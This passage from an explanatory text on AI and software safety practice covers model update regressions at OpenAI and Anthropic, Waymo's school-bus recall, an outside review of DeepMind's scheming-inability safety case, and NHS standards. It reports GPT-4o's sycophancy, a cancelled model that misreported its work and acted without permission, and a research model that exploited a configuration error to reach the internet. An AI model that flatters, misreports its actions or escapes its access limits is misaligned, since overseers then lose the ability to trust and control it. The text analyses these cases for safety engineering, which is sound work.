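The number of answers required depends on how small a change the provider wants to detect. If complaints rise from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise is about

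$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in complaints from 1% to 2% of answers takes about 2,300 answers per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 per group. A large provider can collect that many quickly, but the water company might need months.

Staged release alone was not enough to prevent either failure. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, and OpenAI had run an A/B test. Staging limits how many people a fault reaches, but the provider still has to use a measure that can detect it. Complaints would not have revealed the flattery, because the test group enjoyed it.

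Changes to settings need staging as much as new weights do. OpenAI (2026) reported that a routing change on 14 July 2026 overloaded part of ChatGPT's capacity and caused errors for about 40 minutes until engineers reversed it. Eleven days later, an incompatible configuration update disrupted logins and other functions in two periods of less than an hour each (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers could fix these outages in minutes or hours because failed requests are obvious, unlike slightly worse answers, which look much like normal ones.

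A provider can catch worse answers by sending test questions through its live system all day, along the same route as customers' requests. The tests should cover each combination of model, chip and region, and open a new session each time, because sticky routing could otherwise send every question to the same healthy server. Since the questions are the provider's own, engineers can read all the answers without reading anyone's private conversations. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run such tests continuously. The Codex team also ran tests on its live system. It upgraded the feedback command in its command-line tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it.

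### Whether the promised changes held in 2026

Anthropic had another run of quality problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products. None involved the models' weights, and customers who called them directly through its programming interface were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it accepted, but users objected and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the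 bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

The last change was two sentences in the system prompt that set word limits, such as 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic undid the change four days after release.

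| Problem | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 (free users) | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (first fix) | 30 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
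| Word limits in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |
| ChatGPT outage | 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 40 minutes |

Anthropic only partly kept its 2025 promises. The servers that run the models did not cause the new problems, but the company again struggled to tell real complaints from noise, and its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users reported. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has now promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI made a similar change during its Codex investigation six months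 earlier.

The evidence for OpenAI is better. OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. Its safety report on the August updates to GPT-5.6 includes separate results for the May and June updates to an earlier model, so even monthly updates now get published scores. The clearest test of its promise came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI used tests for deception mostly to track progress in April 2025, but by 2026 a poor result could stop a major release.

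Outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of how it makes these decisions. Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes checks that the company designs and runs itself at each stage from research to public release.

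### What customers can do

Many providers offer a general model name, which they can point to a newer version at any time, and a dated name for a fixed version. A customer who needs stable behaviour should use the dated name. This protects against an update like the one to GPT-4o, but not against faults like Anthropic's, where the weights stayed the same.

Customers therefore need their own test set of a few hundred cases from their real work. They can run the full set before any planned change and a sample of it every day. They should also log the model name, prompt, settings and time of each request. If results get worse, they can check the log to see whether their own software changed at that point, and send the provider specific examples to investigate.

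Access to the same model through a second platform can also help. The corruption and sampling faults of 2025 did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI, and the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer with a tested connection to either platform could have switched and avoided nearly all the faults. If the fault were in the model's weights, the customer would still need a model from another provider.

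When a provider retires a model, the customer has to switch to another by a fixed date and cannot go back. The safest approach is to run the old and new models on the same cases while both are available, and to have someone read every case that only the old one got right. The prompt may also need changes, since wording that suits one model can make another worse. A contract can require several months' notice and an announcement of any change to the model or its default settings. An organisation that cannot accept forced changes can download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it then has to find faults in compilers, chips and settings itself.

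## Waymo and school buses: tracing a fault and testing the fix

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025, some of its cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. This is illegal in every US state when the bus has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. Waymo traced one cause to a software release, updated every car and issued a recall, but its cars continued to pass buses. The public files cover the search for the fault and the dispute over whether the fix worked.

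### Two features that clashed

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

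Each part could have passed its own tests, because the fault appears only when both run together near a loading bus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older feature moves the car if there is at least a 30% chance that the bus is about to pull out. The old prediction method puts that chance at 10% for a loading bus, so the car waits. The new method is more accurate for traffic as a whole but puts the chance at 35% for some loading buses, so the car goes. A test of the new method alone would show an improvement, and a test of the older feature with the old predictions would show no change.

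A system with 50 such features has 1,225 pairs, and no team can test every pair in every kind of traffic. The team can instead choose tests based on hazards. If the hazard log includes "car passes a loading school bus", the complete software should have to handle a set of school bus encounters before every release, whichever part has changed.

A small test set would probably have missed the fault. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week, according to Education Week (2026). At 2,000 a week, they would have had 18,000 encounters during the nine weeks that the faulty software was in wide use. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, or one per 1,500 encounters, although cameras and police must have missed some cases. At that rate, a test with 100 typical encounters would have a 94% chance of missing the fault. Waymo would have needed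 thousands of recorded encounters, or scenes designed to make the two features conflict, such as a loading bus with a fire engine waiting behind it.

### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the 20 August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is back in |
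| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

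Waymo decided to release a fix 38 days after the first known event, and took another 18 days to update the last car. A staged rollout is normally a sensible precaution, but here it also left a known fault in the cars still waiting for the update. Going back to the release before 20 August might have been faster, although the cars would probably have lost unrelated improvements.

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo acted only under public pressure. Waymo says that its own monitoring found the first event. But it dates the diagnosis only to October, when NHTSA began investigating, so it is unclear whether the diagnosis or the investigation came first. The recall did come after Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on 24 November whether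 it had a fix and planned to file a recall.

Waymo's version records let engineers tie the behaviour to one release, even though the feature that moved the cars was older. They also showed exactly which cars had run the faulty software: 3,067, compared with the 2,000 NHTSA had estimated when it opened its investigation. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so nobody had to take one to a garage.

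In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA investigators asked for the software version involved in each incident, and for every relevant design change since March 2020 with the versions before and after it. They also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Together, this information would give a failure rate for each version.

Even with those figures, the effect of the fix alone would be hard to measure, because the November release also contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

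### Violations in Austin after the fix

The best public evidence comes from the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses. The district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

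In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they don't prove that the fix failed, because the rollout had only just begun and some cars did not yet have it.

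Every car had the fix by 17 November, so a fair test of it starts on that date. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

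Waymo told the station that its performance had materially improved since the update. The Austin figures are too small to confirm this. The district had counted 1.5 violations a week before the fix, and there were five in the next eight weeks. About three of those weeks were holidays, so the later rate was roughly one per week of term. If the true rate had stayed at 1.5, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about one in four. The number of Waymo cars on Austin's roads may also have changed.

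Some of the violations probably had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by mid-November, which leaves at least seven unexplained. The recall report describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too soon, but Koopman notes that many of the cars in the videos did not visibly slow. The district's head of transport made the same observation in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

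A blocked view may be another cause. The incident that led to NHTSA's investigation took place in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025. The 20 August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

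A photograph in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) shows Waymo testing its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025. Waymo said it had collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that it was also looking for problems in how its cars recognise a loading bus, which the fix to the priority feature would not have solved.

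### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on 12 January 2026 involved a person as well as software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.

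The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The earlier fault may be unrelated to this violation, since the car stopped and waited until remote assistance gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistance is a control, a measure meant to prevent harm, and here it failed. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, but they aren't necessarily overworked, because most cars need no help most of the time.

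Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 loading school buses a week and ask for help with 2% of them. Even workers who answer 99% of these 60 questions correctly would make a mistake about every 12 days. Hiring better workers would help less than limiting the effect of a single answer. A wrong "yes" delays the car for a minute or so, while a wrong "no" can put a child in danger. Waymo could therefore require two workers to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves off. Requiring two workers to agree helps only if they don't both rely on the same unclear picture.

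### What the regulator has and has not decided

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA writes that "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

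News reports of the query, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), also mention 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure is the district's count from November 2025, so all 19 happened before the rollout was complete.

The majority of the incidents came after the fix, which proves that the cars continued to pass buses, but not that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while NHTSA had almost a year after the fix to find more incidents. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 50 weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.6. People were also looking harder for incidents by then, which would raise the later count.

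Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. April to early November included about 20 weeks of term. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks supports a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin in autumn 2025. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than last winter's figures, provided that Waymo's statement is complete and the districts looked as carefully as before. But it does not show that the November 2025 fix caused the improvement, because Waymo had made other changes since then.

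NHTSA has not decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents. They could have resulted from the original fault in a new form, the other causes seen in Austin and Atlanta, mistakes by remote workers, or a combination of these. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo says no collisions resulted from the fault, and that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. When it announced the recall, it also said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

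A car can be safer on average and still handle one situation badly, so the crash figure does not establish that Waymo's cars are safe around school buses. Koopman also objects that most of Waymo's miles were driven on older software. The timing supports his objection, since Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release.

Koopman compares Waymo's violations per car with human drivers' violations per resident. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars. Human drivers had about 7,000 violations in an area with around 700,000 residents, or about one per 100 people. However, NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 robotaxis and two million miles a week imply that each robotaxi drives 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for this would leave Waymo two or three times worse per mile. That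 is still a bad result, but the estimate is very rough, and violations per bus encounter would be a better measure.

The district's police also point out that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. Koopman takes this as evidence that people learn from tickets and Waymo does not, but the evidence is weak. If only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, most ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. A fleet that runs the same software will also probably repeat violations until the company fixes that software, and a good fix then improves every car.

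### Whether to keep driving near school buses

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman argues that the company should have removed loading school buses from the cars' operational design domain. He suggests several ways to do this, such as avoiding bus stops at the scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

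Stopping service for eight hours each school day would have been expensive and would have left passengers without rides. Treating every stopped bus as loading would have cost far less, but would not have helped if a car failed to recognise the bus. Avoiding bus stops would have helped even then, at least where the timetable was right. Given the possible harm to a child and the number of unexplained violations, Waymo should probably have taken the last two measures until it had evidence that the fix worked.

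Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when its cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and fix the causes, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo began installing the fix on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, days after California barred its cars from freeways. A pause protects people while engineers work on a fix, but the company needs good evidence before it ends the pause.

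### What to add to the hazard log

A single hazard, "car passes a loading school bus", covers all these events. Waymo's own log is not public. A safety team that kept one could have updated the entry as follows:

| When | What the team learned | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The priority feature can make a waiting car move off | A new cause, with a control that puts stopping for the bus ahead of making way |
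| Early November 2025 | The fix is ready | A regression test that replays bus encounters on the complete software before every release |
| Late November 2025 | At least seven Austin violations are unexplained | Separate open causes for cars that never slowed and for signals hidden from view |
| 17 November 2025 | Every car has the fix | A measure of whether it worked, with a limit that triggers a pause |
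| January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | The worker as a control that can fail, with a measured error rate and a backup |

The regression test should require the car to stop in time and stay stopped until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in. It should include the encounter of 22 September and every later violation, along with variations in lighting, traffic and the position of the bus. The team can test the remote workers by mixing recorded bus encounters with known answers into their normal work and counting their mistakes.

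Waymo should measure the fix by the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with loading buses, for each software version. It would have to count these from its cars' recordings, since citations depend on a camera and a police decision. If the old rate was one in 1,500, then 4,500 encounters without an illegal pass would support a lower rate, and at 2,000 encounters a week this would take less than three weeks of term. People should check a sample of the recordings, because a car that fails to recognise a loading bus may also fail to record the encounter as one. Waymo should also sort every illegal pass by cause, so that it could tell whether a violation like the one on 1 December meant that the old fault was back or that another had not been fixed.

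## Google DeepMind's safety case: what an outside review found missing

A robotaxi only drives, but a general-purpose model can answer questions, write code and operate other software, so its developers have to argue that it is safe without knowing everything people will do with it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published such an argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company claimed that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

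*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers checked this argument. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, and their combined time was roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft near the end.

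The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its main claim clearly, releasing its evaluations openly, and explaining its reasoning and some possible weaknesses more fully than most AI companies do. But they could not tell whether the safety case had guided a decision to deploy the model or was only research. The model's public summary cites it, while a later version of DeepMind's safety framework calls this part of its approach exploratory. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also say the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

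### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. As in SMIRK's safety case, each claim rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. Assurance 2.0 also requires a written argument at every step that the evidence is good enough. For example, if a model fails a set of test tasks, someone has to argue that those tasks resemble real use before the result can support a claim about it.

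A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Ordinary oversight did not prevent this mistake, so the assumption is doubtful. Their second example, the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because the firm's loss of over $460 million through a software error in 2012 falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

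Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim. If some doubt remains, the developer has to estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable. DeepMind listed several defeaters itself but neither answered them nor estimated and justified the remaining risk.

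All six reviewers first read the case independently and wrote down their doubts, so they would not influence each other. Many of the final findings already appeared in these initial notes. Two reviewers then searched separate branches of the argument for defeaters and criticised each other's work.

They also weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely a test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

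$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

Suppose a model fails every task in a test of some skill. With invented numbers, a model without the skill would do this 95% of the time, and a model with it 10% of the time. The result is 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the skill, which is fairly strong evidence that it can't do tasks of this kind. A safety case needs the wider claim that the model also lacks the skill in real use, with tools and a memory. If that claim is false, the model might still fail every task 60% of the time, because the test gave it no tools. The ratio is then only about 1.6, so the result is much weaker evidence for the wider claim.

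The reviewers judged that DeepMind's evidence gave moderate support to claims about the tested tasks and weak support to claims about the deployed model. They didn't quantify this support, because any estimates would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence but got little from its results.

### Which system, and where people use it

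The reviewers could not find a definition of the system that DeepMind claimed was safe. The evaluations tested the language model, which is only one part of what people use. The reviewers therefore drew up their own description, with eleven parts:

| Group | Parts |
|---|---|
| People | The person who sets the task, the person who reviews the work |
| Agent software | The program that organises the steps, the text it gives the model, the stored memory |
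| Model | The language model |
| Tools | The gateway through which the model runs code and uses other programs |
| Controls | Access rules, safety monitors, logs, the procedure for incidents |

A fault can start in any of these parts, as Anthropic found in 2025 when Claude's answers got worse although its weights had not changed. Tools and memory can also let a model do things it could not do in a simple test.

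DeepMind also left the environment unclear. It wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A full definition would list the model version, its tools and permissions, the teams that use it and their purposes, and who can shut it down. OpenAI does part of this in its governance framework, which covers released models and, for some risks, models that only its staff use.

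DeepMind's safety case also did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A New York law they consulted uses the same $1 billion but only 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the definition can determine whether an incident counts as severe.

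### A hazard log for a general-purpose model

DeepMind described in prose three ways harm could happen, but the reviewers found no structured hazard log, numerical risk target or criticality rating. The evaluations were described in detail, but the reviewers found nothing that linked each one to a safety requirement or to the level of confidence it had to reach. The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so it may have such records internally.

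Criticality determines how strong the evidence must be. Criticality depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether anyone could control it in time. The reviewers rated DeepMind's case as highly critical. But a general-purpose model needs a separate rating for each main use, because a mistake in a draft email matters much less than a mistake on a live server.

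*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these ratings with the capability levels that Anthropic and DeepMind use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies set those levels themselves, whereas carmakers can follow an international standard. A capability level also describes what a model can do, so it is the same for the draft email and the live server.

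The entry below shows how the missing items fit together for an invented company whose engineers use a general-purpose model as a coding agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4 and agent software 2.3, with a command line and access to the company's code |
| Environment | 500 engineers, who give it 50,000 tasks a year in which it could reach customer records |
| Hazard | The agent deletes customer records |
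| Causes | A vague instruction, or a test program connected to the live database |
| Criticality | High, because the loss is severe and happens in seconds |
| Risk target | At most one permanent loss in ten years |
| Requirements | The agent tries to delete records in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The access check misses at most 1 in 100 attempts. Backups fail at most 1 time in 10. |
| Tests | 3,000 tasks, 300 attempted deletions and 30 restored backups, with no failures |
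| Remaining risk | At most about one permanent loss in 20 years |
| The case lapses | After a change of model, tool or permission, after any deletion of live records, above 100,000 tasks a year, or after six months |

The remaining risk comes from multiplying the three limits:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.05 \text{ losses a year}$$

The target allows two permanent losses per million tasks. By the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 million tasks without a failure to show that the agent alone meets it. With the access check and the backups, it needs 3,330 tests in total. This works only if the agent, the access check and the backups fail independently. If the agent can edit the access check or the backup settings, one mistake could disable every safeguard, so the company has to prevent the agent from changing either.

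### When a safety case lapses

DeepMind limited its case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable conditions. They also point out that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which DeepMind's engineers are working to add because they make the product more useful. The argument could therefore fail well before the four months are over.

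The reviewers want a safety case to state the model version, uses and capability limits it applies to, and the events that require a new assessment. They also want staff to record near misses and odd behaviour in the hazard log. In the coding example, the limit of 100,000 tasks a year follows from the risk target, since doubling the number of tasks would raise expected losses to one every ten years.

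An incident at OpenAI shows how an event can invalidate a safety argument. In September 2026, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Any argument that relied on the model having no internet access became invalid as soon as it gained access. OpenAI now stops the output of these research models if the system it uses to halt them becomes unavailable. This is a good rule for any safety case that depends on a control, because the case holds only while the control works.

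Companies that build on another firm's model have less control over when their safety case stops being valid. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may update the model without notice, so these companies can't freeze the version they assessed.

### Can anyone list the hazards or set failure rates?

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases fit AI badly, partly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so the developer can show only that the model does no worse than the person or program it replaces.

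Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. In most safety cases for advanced AI, they say, developers argue that a model is safe because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but they also rely on design decisions from the whole development process. An AI developer working this way would first try to remove a hazard, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and then reduce the risk that remains. A named person would decide whether to accept the rest. Without this work, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

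Listing hazards is fairly practical for agents. A company can't list every request that users might make, but it can list the databases, accounts and machines that an agent can reach, and add an entry whenever the agent gets a new tool. This works less well when the harm comes from the model's words, as in bad medical advice. Such harm can also come from a missing test rather than a missing entry. In 2025, OpenAI had a rule against flattery but no test for it.

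Estimating failure rates is realistic for common mistakes that a team can check, like the deletions in the example, but much less so for rare disasters. To support a claim that disasters occur in fewer than one in a million uses, a developer would need three million representative uses without one, and nobody knows which uses will be representative a year from now.

Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth, so it does not need an exact failure rate. This would work well for the deleted records, but it helps less with the extreme risks they also discuss. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost no cost is out of proportion, so the principle gives a developer no stopping point.

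### Outside reviews and audits in late 2026

AI companies have started to adopt some of these practices. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. EconoTimes reported that by November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release.

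Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes several items that the reviewers could not find in DeepMind's case. It names the models it covers, defines its terms and lists its limitations. Its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. These describe risks in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely", so a reviewer has no numerical target to compare them with.

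METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, without seeing any other internal evidence. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

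The first results of METR's closer access appeared on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This opinion came almost four months after 15 July, which is as long as DeepMind expected its safety case to last.

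Giving reviewers more access did not make more of the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors.

| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | The developer's influence on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April | Public documents | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
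| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal version of its report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR, November | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Readers can check the review of DeepMind against the public documents, but the reviewers could not know what records DeepMind had kept private. METR knew much more about Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, though it did publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer that withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

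Some critics don't trust METR with this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has twice published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome, which counts against the charge that it is too close. However, Gyges is right about authority, because METR can criticise a decision to release a model but cannot block it.

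Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

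The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. OpenAI supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors, but until they apply, each company and its auditor will largely have to decide what to check. They could begin with the items missing from DeepMind's published case, since an auditor with access can learn within days whether a company has a hazard log or a risk target. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it.

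## Clinical safety in the NHS: hazard logs and the staff to keep them

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards that require a hazard log, a safety case and a named safety officer for health software, whether or not it uses AI. The standards date from 2009, but in early 2025 about 70% of the technologies that NHS organisations reported on had no safety case on file. The average organisation had about one full-time safety officer for all its technologies.

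### What the two standards require

The Data Coordination Board (DCB) published two safety standards, DCB0129 for companies that make health software and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report, a clinical safety officer and a risk management plan. The plan sets out who does the safety work and how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The officer, a registered health or care professional with safety training, reviews the risks and signs off the product before use.

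A manufacturer writes one safety case for its product, and every customer can use it. Each hospital then has to write its own safety case for how it will use the product. This takes a lot of work, but the same software can perform very differently in two hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model did.

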